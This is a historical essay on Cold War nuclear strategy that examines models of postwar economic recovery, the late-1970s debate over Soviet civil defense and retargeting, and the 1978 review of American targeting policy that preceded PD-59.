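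Refineries also stand close together. Sastry and colleagues mapped American plants in the 1980s and calculated that half of refining capacity lay in 21 small target areas. They estimated that 90 weapons could destroy 95 percent of all capacity.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, examined hypothetical attacks on American and Soviet refineries in its 1979 report on the effects of nuclear war. It limited each attacker to ten missiles and assumed that the attacker wanted to delay recovery as long as possible. In the Soviet scenario, 80 one-megaton warheads were used against the 77 largest American refineries. They destroyed 64 percent of American refining capacity and killed about 5 million people if they all exploded in the air, or about 3.2 million if they exploded on the ground.

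In the office's scenario, the United States used seven Poseidon and three Minuteman III missiles, whose warheads were much smaller than the Soviet ones. They destroyed 73 percent of Soviet refining capacity and killed roughly a million people. The office expected years of fuel shortages in both countries and hard choices about who would go without fuel, but it did not expect either economy to collapse permanently.

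These are large effects for ten missiles. Such an attack would have delayed recovery more efficiently than most of the strikes the SIOP planned against Soviet industry. But about a third of American refining capacity survived, along with the ports needed to import fuel. The forecast for an attack that left almost no refining and no imports would depend much more on the model.

### Why the SRI model recovered

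In 1986 Michael Kennedy and Kevin Lewis wrote an essay titled "On Keeping Them Down; or, Why Do Recovery Models Recover So Fast?" The 1973 model by Francis Dresch and Sanford Baum at SRI is good for testing possible answers to that question because it covered a wide range of attacks and its assumptions are documented.

Dresch and Baum divided the economy into 15 sectors. In the general attacks they modeled, the Soviet Union used between 250 and 1,250 one-megaton weapons, placed to destroy the most economic value. The model then divided investment among the sectors to give the best future output while holding consumption to a preset level. New plant took two years to build, 5 percent of capital wore out each year, and an extra dollar of annual output required $1.50 or $2.00 of capital.

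Hill quotes their conclusion that output would take up to a decade to regain its old level after heavy attacks, while Sastry and colleagues give the figure as up to 15 years. The longer figure seems safer, because the projections stopped after nine years and, by the MIT group's reading, the economy had not fully recovered by then even from the 250-megaton attack.

Much of the speed of recovery follows from simple arithmetic. If a country invests a share s of its output, needs v dollars of capital for each dollar of output, and loses a fraction d of its capital each year, output grows at about s/v − d. If the government holds down consumption so that 30 percent of output goes into investment, SRI's figures of $2.00 for v and 5 percent for d give growth of 0.30/2 − 0.05, or 10 percent a year. At that rate, an economy that has lost half its output returns to its old level in a little over seven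 years, ignoring construction delays.

At 10 percent growth, destroying half of an economy delays recovery by seven years, and destroying half of what remains adds only another seven. A loss of 70 percent would delay recovery by about 13 years. If the enemy invested only 20 percent of its output, growth would be 5 percent and recovery from the same loss would take about 25 years. The delay therefore depends as much on how much the survivors save as on how much the attack destroys, and planners in Nebraska could estimate the destruction much better than the saving.

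An earlier RAND model had given a similar result. In 1958 Paul Clark simulated the total destruction of the 50 largest American metropolitan areas, which held more than half of the country's manufacturing. According to Hill, output after ten years reached 89 percent of its pre-attack level if investment stayed constant, and 128 percent if the government froze consumption for the first five years and put the gains into new capital.

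The growth formula only works if the economy can turn savings into the plants it needs. The model was too optimistic about this, as SRI's own simulation of a 250-megaton attack on refineries shows. The attack left about 10 percent of refining capacity. National output was 24 percent of its preattack level in the first year and 22 percent in the second, then jumped to 61 percent in the third and reached 94 percent by the fifth. The jump came in the third year because the model allowed two years for construction, so the new refineries all opened together. Sastry and colleagues call this wildly unrealistic, since builders would have been putting up refineries during a fuel shortage.

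Dresch and Baum acknowledged that steady recovery after the second year was "built into the models". They thought this was realistic because firm government control would suppress political and economic disturbances. They also described their results as upper limits on recovery. The MIT group's criticism is fair against anyone who used the results as a forecast, but SRI had offered something closer to a best case.

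### Confidence and collapse

In 1980 a consulting firm, Pugh-Roberts Associates, built a very different model for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). It used system dynamics, a method in which a computer updates hundreds of quantities in small steps and lets each affect the others. The model had no built-in tendency to return to growth. It included debt, prices, shortages and public confidence. When output fell, people lost confidence and some worked less or stopped working, which reduced output further.

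The firm first simulated an attack that destroyed 10 percent of everything in the model, including people and industry. Output dropped by 10 percent and then resumed growing at its old rate. When the attack destroyed 50 percent, output halved and then stagnated at about a third of what the surviving resources could have produced. When the analysts repeated this second attack but held public confidence at its normal level, growth returned to its old rate. Hill reports that they placed the threshold for a downward spiral between 25 and 50 percent destruction.

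The model's pessimistic results for large attacks therefore depended largely on assumptions about how people would react. The analysts based these assumptions on past disasters, none of which came close to the loss of half the country. Experts disagreed about how survivors would behave. Greene and colleagues cite the psychiatrist Robert Lifton, who studied survivors of Hiroshima and took a pessimistic view, and the researchers Charles Fritz and Peter Nordlie, who had spent years studying people in disasters and expected survivors to adapt well.

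Sastry and colleagues write that the FEMA model predicted collapse after an attack much smaller than SRI's. This doesn't describe the 1980 experiments very well, since a small loss led to recovery and the loss of half the country led to stagnation. The finding of collapse after a small attack comes mainly from the MIT group's own work with the model.

### The MIT attack on energy

The MIT group looked for the smallest attack that would bring down the American economy, and focused on liquid fuel. Its hypothetical "counter-energy" attack used 239 weapons, 85 of 550 kilotons and 154 of 200 kilotons, which was under 2 percent of the Soviet arsenal by the usual measure. The targets were refineries, commercial ports, the strategic oil reserve and the main pipeline junctions. The attack destroyed over 95 percent of working refining capacity but only 8 percent of manufacturing as a whole. About 20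 million people died immediately and 5 million were injured, because many targets were in cities.

The original FEMA model could not represent this attack because it combined petroleum with electricity, gas, coal and water in one energy sector, of which petroleum made up 30 percent. Destroying all the petroleum in that model would have cut every user's energy by 30 percent and left most trucks running. The MIT group changed the model so that vehicles fell idle in proportion to the loss of liquid fuel and returned to use as the country rebuilt refineries, developed other fuels or built vehicles that did not need oil.

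With these changes, the group concluded that such an attack could cause a complete and long-lasting collapse, by which it meant the end of a nationally integrated economy. It expected pockets of local activity to survive. Most of the population might starve within months, and the survivors might live at near-medieval levels for decades. The group also warned that the trends in its results were more reliable than the numbers.

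SRI and MIT simulated similar attacks but got very different results. SRI's attack used 250 weapons against refineries and left 10 percent of refining capacity. MIT's used 239 smaller weapons, hit ports and pipelines as well, and left about 5 percent. SRI's simulated economy had almost recovered in five years, while MIT's had crashed. The extra damage to imports explains some of the difference, but most of it must come from the models.

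The MIT group's change is close to the fixed-proportions case in the earlier example, where losing a cheap input stops the activity that depends on it. This is more reasonable for fuel and transport than for most inputs. In the 1980s petroleum supplied nearly 98 percent of the energy used in American transport, and passenger travel by road and air accounted for less than 30 percent of the total. Rationing private cars would not have made up for the loss. The group also estimated that switching boilers and power plants to other fuels would save a total of about 4 percent of petroleum use.

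Much then depended on how long the fuel shortage would last. The MIT group had no historical case to go by, so it had to assume a duration, a problem it had criticized in SRI's work. It tested several durations, using an attack that destroyed 40 percent of the population and of every industry. Without special damage to fuel, the economy regained its preattack output in about 25 years. If the attack also crippled transport and the bottleneck lasted up to a year and a half, output stayed at about a quarter of its preattack level for all 25 years. If the bottleneck lasted three years, output stayed at about a tenth.

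It is somewhat surprising that an eighteen-month shortage should hold down an economy for a generation. The group attributes this to the lack of transport, without which the country could not build the machines it needed to build more machines. That is plausible for the first few years, but it is less clear why people could not find a way around the problem in the following twenty years. A model with limited substitution tends to understate their chances of doing so.

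The MIT group's other assumptions favored recovery. It usually left out psychological effects, never included fallout, assumed that banks and records survived, and let the country rebuild its fuel supply without taking investment from anything else. These assumptions make the result harder to dismiss. The safest reading is that an attack on liquid fuel could have caused damage far out of proportion to its size, and that the years before fuel returned would have mattered most. The claim that the economy would then have stayed down for decades is much weaker.

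### What the models left out

Another possible answer to Kennedy and Lewis's question is that the modeled economies recovered quickly because the models left out things that slow recovery. Several large omissions did make the modeled recovery faster, but others made it slower.

Management is probably the most important factor. An input-output model in effect assumes that someone knows what has survived and sends it where it will do most good. In 1979 the Analytical Assessments Corporation built a small model without this assumption. Over 24 simulated months, the same economy could recover or collapse depending on how well officials handled food, labor and communications. Greene and colleagues came to a similar view after reviewing the research and consulting more than forty experts. They concluded that no single factor ruled out recovery, that nobody could prove the country would recover,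 and that the main unknowns concerned management and behavior rather than physical resources.

Most models also assumed a working currency, which Germany lacked after 1945. The occupying powers kept prices close to their 1936 levels while people held far more money than there were goods to buy. Firms had little reason to produce, and workers had little reason to earn wages they couldn't spend. Output stagnated until June 1948, when the authorities issued a new currency, lifted many controls and changed the tax system. Hill notes that other causes may have contributed, but the case suggests that a country without a working currency can leave usable factories idle for years, and that a good reform can end the delay quickly, regardless of what an attacker has destroyed. Leaving out money therefore makes recovery look too fast.

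The effect of leaving out survivors' behavior is harder to judge. The omission made the forecasts too optimistic if Lifton was right, but it did little harm if survivors would have worked as hard as Fritz and Nordlie expected. In that case, the FEMA model was too pessimistic.

Repeat attacks would almost certainly slow recovery. The MIT group assumed a single swift attack with no fighting afterward, and Hill found little substantive research on a long nuclear conflict. If one side could keep striking rebuilt plants, the results would change completely. The attacker could use SRI's two-year construction period to strike again. Planners could not use the models to estimate how many weapons the secure reserve force would need for this, or how long that force would have to last.

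Treating all the plants in a sector as identical also makes recovery look easier, because it lets surviving capacity of one kind stand in for destroyed capacity of another. In the MIT group's example, an attack destroys all the steel mills but spares the aluminum smelters. Every industry in the model still gets some metal, although nobody can easily make a locomotive shaft out of aluminum.

Most of the models also made recovery look too fast by leaving out the effects of nuclear war on climate and farming, which could have cut food supplies even in places no weapon hit.

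Other omissions made recovery look too slow. Early input-output models allowed no improvisation, but a 1980 study cited by Hill proposed a simple emergency unit that could produce diesel fuel much sooner than a rebuilt refinery. When Henry Peskin of the Institute for Defense Analyses added extra shifts to his model in 1965, output per person roughly doubled. Most models also ignored foreign trade, even though many countries might have escaped direct attack and had goods to sell.

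Taken together, the omissions probably made the SRI type of model too optimistic, mainly because good management and a sound currency are big assumptions. No one knows how many years the omitted factors would add to the recovery time, so correcting for them widens the range of estimates without producing a better single forecast.

### Using the models against the Soviet Union

A targeting staff would have had to apply this work to the Soviet economy, which few models covered. In 1968 Peter Strell, working for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, compared the Soviet Union and the United States after each had received 1,000 one-megaton warheads. In his model, which had only six sectors, the Soviet Union could produce 73 percent of its prewar output in the first year after the war and the United States 56 percent. The SRI study of 1973 also covered both countries, and in 1983 the firm Decision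 Science Applications simulated attacks on the Soviet economy with a model that always chose the most efficient path to recovery.

The institutional gaps might have mattered differently in the Soviet Union. Soviet planners already allocated materials by order, so a currency collapse might have disrupted production less than in the United States. But a centrally run economy could suffer more from losing its ministries. The American models could not show which effect was larger.

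An optimistic model is also less of a problem for an attacker than for a defender. A civil defense official who plans on SRI's upper limit may be badly unprepared if recovery is slower. But a war planner who wants to be sure of delaying the enemy can reasonably assume the fastest recovery the enemy might achieve, because the actual delay should be at least as long as the model predicts. This only works if the model gives the fastest possible recovery, which is doubtful for one that ignores foreign help and emergency methods.

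No such minimum became the official measure of an attack. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a government paper that drew on work by the Defense Department, the arms control agency and the intelligence community, agreed that postwar survival and recovery would be a more meaningful measure. But it estimated only deaths and damage to military, leadership and economic targets, because the available methods did not yet allow analysts to do more.

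## Soviet civil defense and the first argument over retargeting, 1976–1980

In the late 1970s, American officials had to decide how to respond to apparent Soviet preparations for recovering from a nuclear war. The Soviet Union planned to evacuate its cities before a war and to protect its workers and factories, and some American analysts thought it could rebuild within four years of an all-out attack. If they were right, the recovery targeting that Schlesinger had ordered in 1974 would fail. The United States could respond by retargeting, which here means assigning existing weapons to different targets to counter an enemy's protective measures. The debate over this option is the closest historical episode to a test of whether an attacker can cancel a rival's advantage in recovery. It was tested only on paper, though the participants had to quantify their claims.

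### What the Soviet Union had prepared

Early in 1976 Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld reported an "asymmetry" in civil defense that weakened the credibility of the American deterrent. At a hearing that April, printed as the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976), Senator William Proxmire said "asymmetry" sounded to him like "gap", and that the country had spent a lot of money closing gaps that did not exist. Paul Nitze, a former arms negotiator, told the same hearing that unprotected Americans were hostages whom Soviet leaders could use to deter retaliation.

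The Soviet program was large. According to *The Effects of Nuclear War*, more than 100,000 people worked for it full time. Planners had assigned each city resident to a collective farm, where evacuees would dig simple shelters if they found none. Essential workers would have blast shelters at their plants. Manuals told factory managers how to protect machinery, and official doctrine favored dispersing industry. The National Security Council's *Civil Defense Overview Report Summary*, written around 1978, estimated that copying the program in the United States would cost about $2 billion a year, at a time when the federal government was spending about $140 million on civil defense.

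In July 1978, the Central Intelligence Agency published its finding that the Soviet Union probably had hardened shelters for about 110,000 leaders, 12 to 24 percent of the work force at key plants, and at least 10 to 20 percent of city dwellers. Most city dwellers would therefore depend on evacuation, which would take two or three days, or up to a week in the largest cities. The agency estimated that a worst-case attack could kill or injure well over 100 million people, and that a week of preparation could reduce casualties to the low tens of millions.

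The agency was much less impressed by the protection of industry. It found that the Soviets had done little to disperse or protect economic installations, and concluded that their measures could not prevent massive industrial damage. The National Security Council's review also found that the Soviets were hardening and dispersing industry slowly, or in some cases not at all.

### Boeing buries its machines

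The most optimistic estimate of what the Soviet Union could save came from Thomas K. Jones, a manager at the Boeing Aerospace Company. Jones had advised the American delegation to the arms talks from 1971 to 1974, when he believed that no defense against nuclear war was possible. In November 1976 he told Proxmire's committee that studying the Soviet program had changed his mind. His testimony and Boeing's report are in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Industrial Base* (1977).

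Boeing gave its facilities director, John Potter, the Soviet manuals and a book by the head of a Moscow ball-bearing plant, and asked him to use their methods to protect its machine shop at Auburn, Washington. The main danger was blast, measured in pounds per square inch (psi) above normal air pressure. Industrial buildings are significantly damaged at 2 to 5 psi and completely destroyed at about 10, and the falling structure wrecks the machines inside.

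Potter's team first considered steel canopies, but canopies built for higher pressures were too heavy and expensive. Packing a machine in earth or sandbags, as a Soviet manual proposed, was cheaper and would protect it up to about 80 psi. Beyond that, the shock passing through the soil would break the machine. The team's solution was to set the machine on plastic foam, surround it with bags of metal chips and cover everything with soil. The chips absorbed the shock, and the soil formed an arch that carried the load around the machine. The team calculated that this would work at 200 to 300 psi.

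Boeing tested the idea in October 1976, when the Defense Nuclear Agency set off an explosion equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT in New Mexico. A large grinding machine survived 200 psi with a dented lamp. A minibike buried where the blast pressure reached 600 psi started after about five minutes of cranking, and someone drove it away. The blast crushed aluminum tubing next to the minibike because too little soil covered it.

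These were good tests of whether a buried machine could survive a blast, but they did not show whether Soviet factories could bury their machines in time. Jones admitted that he did not know how far the factories had prepared. He estimated that Soviet industry could protect itself in three days if most factories had plans, materials and trained workers, and in four to six weeks if they did not. Soviet planners also wanted industry to keep running during an evacuation. Since buried machines could not be used, the planners would have had to choose between production during the crisis and saving machines for after the war.

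### The claim of recovery in two to four years

Jones assumed that the Soviet Union would strike first, that about half of the American arsenal would survive, and that the United States would fire everything it had left. If the Soviets had evacuated their cities and dug shelters, he expected 98 percent of the Soviet population to survive and about 5 million people to die. If they had done neither, he expected between 70 and 105 million deaths. He estimated that the Soviet Union would recover in two to four years and the United States in about twelve.

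Some of his assumptions were cautious. He counted everyone who received a radiation dose of 200 rads as dead, although about half of people survive 450 rads, and he gave the Soviets no credit for medical care. But he also assumed that the Soviets would follow their plans and have enough food.

The recovery times are harder to defend. Boeing derived them from earlier studies and from the experience of several countries after the Second World War. It estimated that losing half the work force would delay recovery three times as long as losing half the capital, so an evacuation that saved nearly all the workers would remove most of the delay. But the recovery models show that a shortage of one essential product can hold back an economy that still has plenty of workers.

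Proxmire asked whether the United States could cripple Soviet production by hitting a few choke points. Jones answered that the search for an "Achilles heel" had so far failed, and that a detailed study had found no way to delay recovery by attacking transport. Boeing's own report gives some reason to doubt him. Boeing applied the protective measures to the Seattle area and found that some production could restart within 4 to 12 weeks. Output could reach half of capacity in about a year, but only if fuel supplies survived, and all the area's fuel facilities were close to primary targets. The Office of Technology Assessment's scenario of a ten-missile attack on refineries suggests that the Soviet Union had a similar weakness.

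Representative Parren Mitchell said it was hard to believe that a country could recover rapidly after an all-out attack, and objected to Jones's use of Hiroshima, where trains had run again within days. Jones replied that Boeing had also modeled the whole Soviet economy. Proxmire asked what would happen if the attacks continued every week or every month. Jones answered only that his calculation already assumed the United States would fire everything it had left. He did not consider a smaller attack followed by others.

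Jones also emphasized that the surviving American weapons could kill unprotected people in at most 3 percent of Soviet territory. But Boeing estimated that the 200 largest Soviet cities covered only about a quarter of 1 percent. Simple shelters would shrink the lethal area to a third of 1 percent, still more than the cities' combined area. By Boeing's own numbers, then, people in the cities would have to leave, because shelters there could not save them.

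### Aiming at evacuees

Jones and his critics agreed that an attacker could offset shelters inside cities. Jones told Proxmire that the Soviet Union could probably overcome large American city shelters for less than they cost to build. In December 1978, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency published its own analysis, estimating that blast shelters might reduce Soviet deaths by a fifth. The agency added that the United States could cancel this gain by aiming more weapons at cities, using bombers and submarines put on alert during the crisis.

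Evacuation, however, could save many lives, according to a written answer Jones gave the committee. The committee had asked what would happen if the United States aimed 2,500 submarine warheads at the eleven largest Soviet cities and the countryside around them. Jones calculated that 29 million people, including local farmers, would be spread over this area at 190 per square mile. Each warhead would kill people in simple shelters within 4,700 feet, an area of 2.5 square miles containing about 475 people. All 2,500 would kill about 1.2 million, or 4 percent of the people there. In a city with 10,000 people per square mile, one warhead with the same lethal area would kill 25,000.

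Jones estimated that if the United States attacked evacuees across the whole country, 96 to 97 percent of the population would survive instead of 98 percent, which means roughly 8 to 10 million deaths. *The Effects of Nuclear War* reports far higher estimates from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The agency expected 25 to 35 million deaths after an evacuation if the United States did not target the evacuees, and about 50 million if it did. If the United States also used its reserve weapons and exploded its warheads on the ground to create more fallout, the agency expected 70 to 85 million deaths, even after a perfect evacuation.

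Most of the disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about fallout protection and the size of the attack. The agency assumed that a third to two-thirds of evacuees would have little protection from fallout, while Boeing assumed that everyone's shelter would reduce radiation by a factor of 200. In a 1977 study, Boeing estimated that a full evacuation would hold deaths to 2 percent of the population with hasty shelters and 8 percent without. If people had walked for only a day, 4 percent would die with shelters and 27 percent without. That 27 percent is about 70 million people, the low end of the agency's worst case.

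Oak Ridge National Laboratory had found that American families could build a shelter in 24 to 36 hours if they had tools and instructions. Digging would be much harder in frozen or muddy ground. The number of deaths therefore depended at least as much on how well Soviet civilians dug shelters as on how the United States aimed its weapons.

The National Security Council's review compared the same attack with and without retargeting. The table gives the review's estimates of the share of each population that would survive the immediate effects of a major war in the mid-1980s.

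| Population | People not targeted | People targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet, in cities | 60–80% | 50–65% |
| Soviet, evacuated | 80–90% | 70–80% |
| American, in cities | 35–65% | 25–40% |
| American, evacuated | 60–90% | 50–70% |

According to the table, if the Soviets evacuated their cities, retargeting would kill about 26 million more people, or a tenth of the Soviet population. Even so, more Soviet citizens would survive than if they had stayed at home, whether or not the United States was aiming at people. In a note in the CIA's copy, apparently about these figures, someone attributed them to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and objected that they were based on a much larger attack and no careful Soviet planning. If so, the table may overstate the effect of retargeting.

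Targeting evacuees would also have worked against the goal of delaying recovery. Jones pointed out that ground bursts would halve the area in which each weapon destroyed industry, and that most of the weapons would fall where there was no industry. He concluded that the Soviet Union would recover sooner. His argument is strong if the number of weapons is fixed, but weaker if the attacker adds reserve weapons to the main attack, as the arms control agency supposed. Using the reserve, however, would leave the United States with nothing for later threats. American policy since 1974 had in any case ruled out targeting the population as such.

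### Aiming at protected industry

An attacker could do much more against protected factories, because nearly all of them would stay in place. The Soviet Union had moved some 1,500 industrial enterprises east by rail in 1941, but Boeing cited reports that emptying one factory took about ten days, so the Soviets could have moved only a selected few in a nuclear crisis.

Lowering the height of burst would offset some hardening. A warhead that explodes high up spreads moderate pressure, enough to knock down ordinary buildings, over a wide area. If it explodes lower, the pressure directly beneath it is much greater. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that a lower burst would only slightly reduce the area under moderate pressure, and that sufficiently accurate weapons exploded lower could destroy even missile silos. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency called attempts to harden factories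 above ground "a futile exercise" and said that even buried plants could not survive if an enemy targeted them.

Hardening could still save machines that were not directly under a warhead. Much of the efficiency of attacking industry came from plants standing close enough together for one warhead to destroy several. If hardening meant that each plant needed a near hit, the attacker would have to use more or larger weapons, or spare some less important plants. Jones calculated that if the machinery in the eleven largest cities could withstand 40 psi, the same 2,500 warheads, each aimed at an individual factory, would destroy only half of those cities' productive capacity. The cities held about a fifth of Soviet industry, so the national loss would be about 10 percent.

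The National Security Council's review instead expected damage of 70 to 90 percent to "the identified industrial target base", regardless of civil defense measures. The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they differ in what they cover. Jones complained that the target lists in official studies covered only a small fraction of Soviet industry, and the Joint Chiefs had given a similar warning about the war-supporting base. But his 10 percent estimate assumed that every factory in those cities had hardened its machinery, and American intelligence had found little sign of that. The official estimate is the better guide to damage on the target list in 1978, but not to how much of the whole economy would survive.

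Dispersal was the hardest protection to offset. The review concluded that an attacker could overcome hardening by changing the type, number or burst height of its weapons, whereas spreading out people and plants made the same level of damage much more expensive to inflict. Boeing described a Soviet site whose buildings stood almost a quarter of a mile apart, and estimated that destroying it would take eight times the megatonnage needed for a typical American complex with the same floor area. It also reported that the Soviet Union had put more than three-quarters of its new industry outside the large cities over the previous decade. But new plants were only part of Soviet industry, and Boeing was describing what would happen if the sites it had observed became typical. Dispersing Soviet industry would have taken decades, although in the 1970s the population could be dispersed within a week.

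### Timing

The attacker could also change when it struck. The National Security Council's review found that attacking halfway through an evacuation would kill more people than attacking after it was complete. But the United States would have to strike first to exploit this. Jones estimated that Soviet retaliation would then kill about 130 million Americans.

Waiting was more practical. According to the review, the Soviet Union probably could not keep its cities empty for much more than a month, or keep production going if attacks came every few days. In *The Effects of Nuclear War*, the Office of Technology Assessment wrote that the Soviet government could either put surviving workers and plants to full use and expose them to another strike, or protect them and produce less. An attacker could therefore slow recovery just by holding weapons in reserve, and could use them against any industry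 that recovered quickly.

According to the review, many American strategic forces were unsuited to strikes spread over a long period, though improvements to the Minuteman missile force were expected to change this substantially by 1983. The review also listed long nuclear campaigns among the subjects that nobody had examined carefully.

### The official judgment

The review gave Carter several options. One was to treat civil defense as a myth and adjust American forces or targets if Soviet protection improved. Another was to protect Americans well enough that similar shares of both countries would survive. Carter signed PD-41, his civil defense directive, in September 1978. Brzezinski (1980) wrote in *The Carter Transformation of Our Strategic Doctrine* that the directive revived the view that defenses were part of the strategic balance, "even if only a small part".

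In the same memorandum, Brzezinski told Carter that dispersing the Soviet population, even partially, might mean tens of millions more initial survivors, and that changes in American targeting could not significantly reduce the difference. His claim is consistent with the review's table, in which evacuation saves at least as many lives when people are targeted as when they are not. It is hard to reconcile with the arms control agency's worst case, but that case required the United States to use its reserves to kill evacuees.

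Brzezinski was writing about people who survived the attack, not about industry or recovery. In Winter's model of a postwar economy, saving people without saving factories or food leaves each worker with less capital and food. Boeing expected the opposite, because it regarded the work force as the most important resource for rebuilding and thought evacuation would put people close to farms. The National Security Council's review recorded both views and left the question open.

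## The 1978 review, PD-59 and the move toward leadership targets, 1977–1988

While the National Security Council weighed Soviet civil defense, another group of officials studied whether the United States should target Soviet recovery at all. Carter requested the study in August 1977 as a follow-up to PD-18, his first directive on national strategy. Harold Brown, his Secretary of Defense, gave the work to Leon Sloss, a former State Department official. Carter's 1980 guidance no longer included the goal of prolonging Soviet recovery, although American weapons were still aimed at Soviet industry.

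### Doubts about the first objective

In April 1977 Brzezinski asked how many Soviet citizens would die if the SIOP targeted people instead of industry. Brown (1977), in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to the President's Assistant*, gave estimates calculated by hand because the Pentagon's databases did not allow precise ones. Brzezinski also wanted the new study to examine a strike on 70 percent of Soviet "recovery resources", according to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012). Schlesinger's 1974 guidance had used the same figure.

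Sloss's team finished its review in November 1978. Brown sent Carter the team's summary and advised him to have the National Security Council reconsider the aim of impeding recovery (Brown 1978, *Nuclear Targeting Policy Review*). One of his reasons was that the government had only a limited understanding of how recovery worked, as distinct from how to target industrial capacity.

The reviewers confirmed that impeding recovery still had the highest priority of the four objectives for a general war, but they doubted that it should. They thought a threat to destroy large parts of the Soviet population and industry might not be the best deterrent, particularly in a conflict short of general war.

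The reviewers also doubted that the attack would achieve Schlesinger's goal. It would clearly cut Soviet output sharply, but they could not say whether it would hold back recovery in the long term, which the recovery models show is a separate question.

In their most damaging finding, the reviewers said they had "no confidence" that, if both sides launched massive attacks, the American plan would make Soviet recovery take longer than American recovery. Schlesinger had defined his goal as postwar power relative to the enemy's, so an attack that kept the Soviet Union down for twenty years would fail if the United States needed thirty to recover. The reviewers meant that they did not know which country would recover first, not that they expected it to be the Soviet Union.

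The plan was also meant to stop the Soviet army from seizing industry abroad, but the reviewers expected this to fail in many cases. The target list for conventional forces included only fixed installations. Given some warning, Soviet troops would leave their bases and take their supplies with them, so many of the weapons would hit empty or half-empty barracks. The Soviet Union would then still have enough of an army to take valuable industry in Western Europe and the Middle East, which it could use to rebuild even if American strikes had destroyed its own.

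The reviewers recognized that surviving skilled workers would be important to recovery, but they recommended against targeting people. They saw no reason to think that doing so would deter better than targeting the army, the government and selected parts of the economy. Targeting people would also take many more weapons if Soviet civil defense worked. The reviewers left open whether planners should prepare a special set of targets for attacking people who had evacuated or taken shelter.

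### China's 125 cities

The reviewers were blunter about China, writing that the United States did not understand how the country would recover and was "quite arbitrary" in assigning value to Chinese targets. Schlesinger's rule required at least one weapon on industry in each of 125 Chinese urban areas. This accounted for much of the force that the plan reserved for China, although 25 of those areas held more than half of the country's industry. The reviewers also doubted that threatening industry would deter a mainly agrarian country from attacking its neighbors.

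They recommended taking China out of the SIOP and covering it with smaller separate options and the secure reserve force. By then China was on better terms with the United States and posed no strategic nuclear threat. Brown told his colleagues in April 1979 that the weapons assigned to China, mostly carried by bombers, would be more useful against the Soviet Union. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, worried about how Moscow would react to a leak. In May 1980 Odom and Welch, two members of Brzezinski's staff, sent him a draft directive that assigned China to preplanned options for the reserve force (*Nuclear Employment PD*, 1980). The government still censors one line at the same point in the final text.

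### Four alternatives

The reviewers offered four alternatives to existing policy. All kept some ability to destroy Soviet society in retaliation, but they gave industry different roles.

| Alternative | Main change | Role of attacks on industry |
|---|---|---|
| a | More flexible plans, and forces and communications that last longer | Still the backbone of deterrence, but with "impeding recovery" redefined in words that remain secret |
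| b | Deny the Soviet Union any confidence of a favorable outcome | Long-term recovery no longer an objective of the SIOP; attacks held back while the Soviets spare American cities and industry |
| c | Add a better ability to limit damage, through more counterforce weapons and stronger defenses | No separate change described |
| d | Rely more heavily on assured destruction | The central threat, measured in industry, people or cities |

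Supporters of alternative b thought it would protect allies better and give the United States more reasonable aims if a war began. Opponents feared that if the United States seemed readier to fight a nuclear war, it would be worse at preventing one. Critics of alternative c mainly objected that the Soviet Union could counter whatever the United States built. Alternative d would avoid the cost of more flexible and durable forces but leave a president few choices and unsettle the allies.

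Brown told Carter that the United States should adopt at least alternative b, which explicitly removed long-term recovery from the SIOP's objectives, and consider moving toward c as far as the budget allowed.

### Industry as a hostage

Officials had argued in 1973 for withholding attacks on recovery targets in a limited conflict so that Soviet leaders would still have something to lose. Such attacks would also remove the Soviet Union's reason to spare American factories. The reviewers therefore wanted planners to be able to withhold the attacks as long as substantial American cities and industry survived.

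This required weapons that could be held in reserve. The reviewers thought the secure reserve force and its communications might have to last for weeks or months, and found that they could not. Small daily losses add up over such a period. If a country loses 1 percent of its remaining reserved weapons each day, about 74 percent are left after thirty days, and at 5 percent a day, about 21 percent are left.

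Missiles in silos were a poor choice for the reserve because a Soviet strike might destroy them before they were used. Submarines were much safer but harder to reach with orders. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* (1979), military briefers told senior officials that passing an order from the airborne command posts to the submarines was very uncertain, but that fairly simple and inexpensive changes would help a good deal. They also expected a Soviet attack to destroy nearly all the other major links in the command system soon after it began.

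The reserve's provisional targets were mostly economic ones of low priority, which the reviewers thought would do little to coerce the Soviet Union after a war. They wanted a reserve at least as strong as the Soviet one at every stage of a long conflict, and expected the United States to choose its targets during the war. They suggested that, until the United States had the intelligence to do this, it should aim the reserve at places that would stay valuable after a first attack, such as bomber bases.

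A reserve that could last for months would also have made repeated strikes on rebuilt industry more practical, but the reviewers were designing it to protect the United States from coercion and preserve the balance of forces.

In December 1978 Sloss circulated draft orders to carry out the less controversial recommendations (*Nuclear Targeting Policy Review*, 1978). The Joint Chiefs were to give the reserve more of the least vulnerable weapons and to find alternative targets for it within nine months. They were also to divide the SIOP into "building blocks", packages of targets that a president could combine in different ways. According to the drafts, the purpose was to strengthen deterrence, not to create forces for fighting a nuclear war.

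### Two kinds of industry

Brzezinski's interagency committee discussed the review in April 1979. At the first meeting Spurgeon Keeny, the deputy director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said the reviewers wanted to shift emphasis from cities and industry to military targets. Brown replied that the shift was small. Brzezinski and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought the real deterrent to Soviet leaders was the threat to their population, and Brown disagreed with them too.

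The committee turned to industry on April 26. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* (1979) show Brown opening with the remark that he saw little practical distinction between targeting recovery resources and targeting cities and industry in general. The participants then separated two sets of targets:

- War-supporting industry was a fairly small set. The United States could attack it during the fighting, with or without special care to limit deaths.
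- General industry was a very large set, practically the same as the one planners were already attacking to suppress recovery. The United States could hold this attack back to counter coercion and perhaps end the war.

Walter Slocombe, a Pentagon official, estimated that an attack on war-supporting industry might kill 10 to 15 million people if planners took no care to limit deaths. Brown thought careful targeting could keep the number quite low. The reviewers expected any large attack on recovery targets to kill at least tens of millions unless civil defense worked. The government still censors the number of installations in both target sets, so readers cannot tell how much smaller the war-supporting set was.

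Brzezinski thought that attacks on war-supporting industry might make sense in a limited but sustained conflict. Brown cautioned that their value depended on the circumstances, such as whether Soviet armies were fighting and needed the factories' output. LeMay had expected a war too short for lost production to matter, but it might matter in a war lasting weeks or months.

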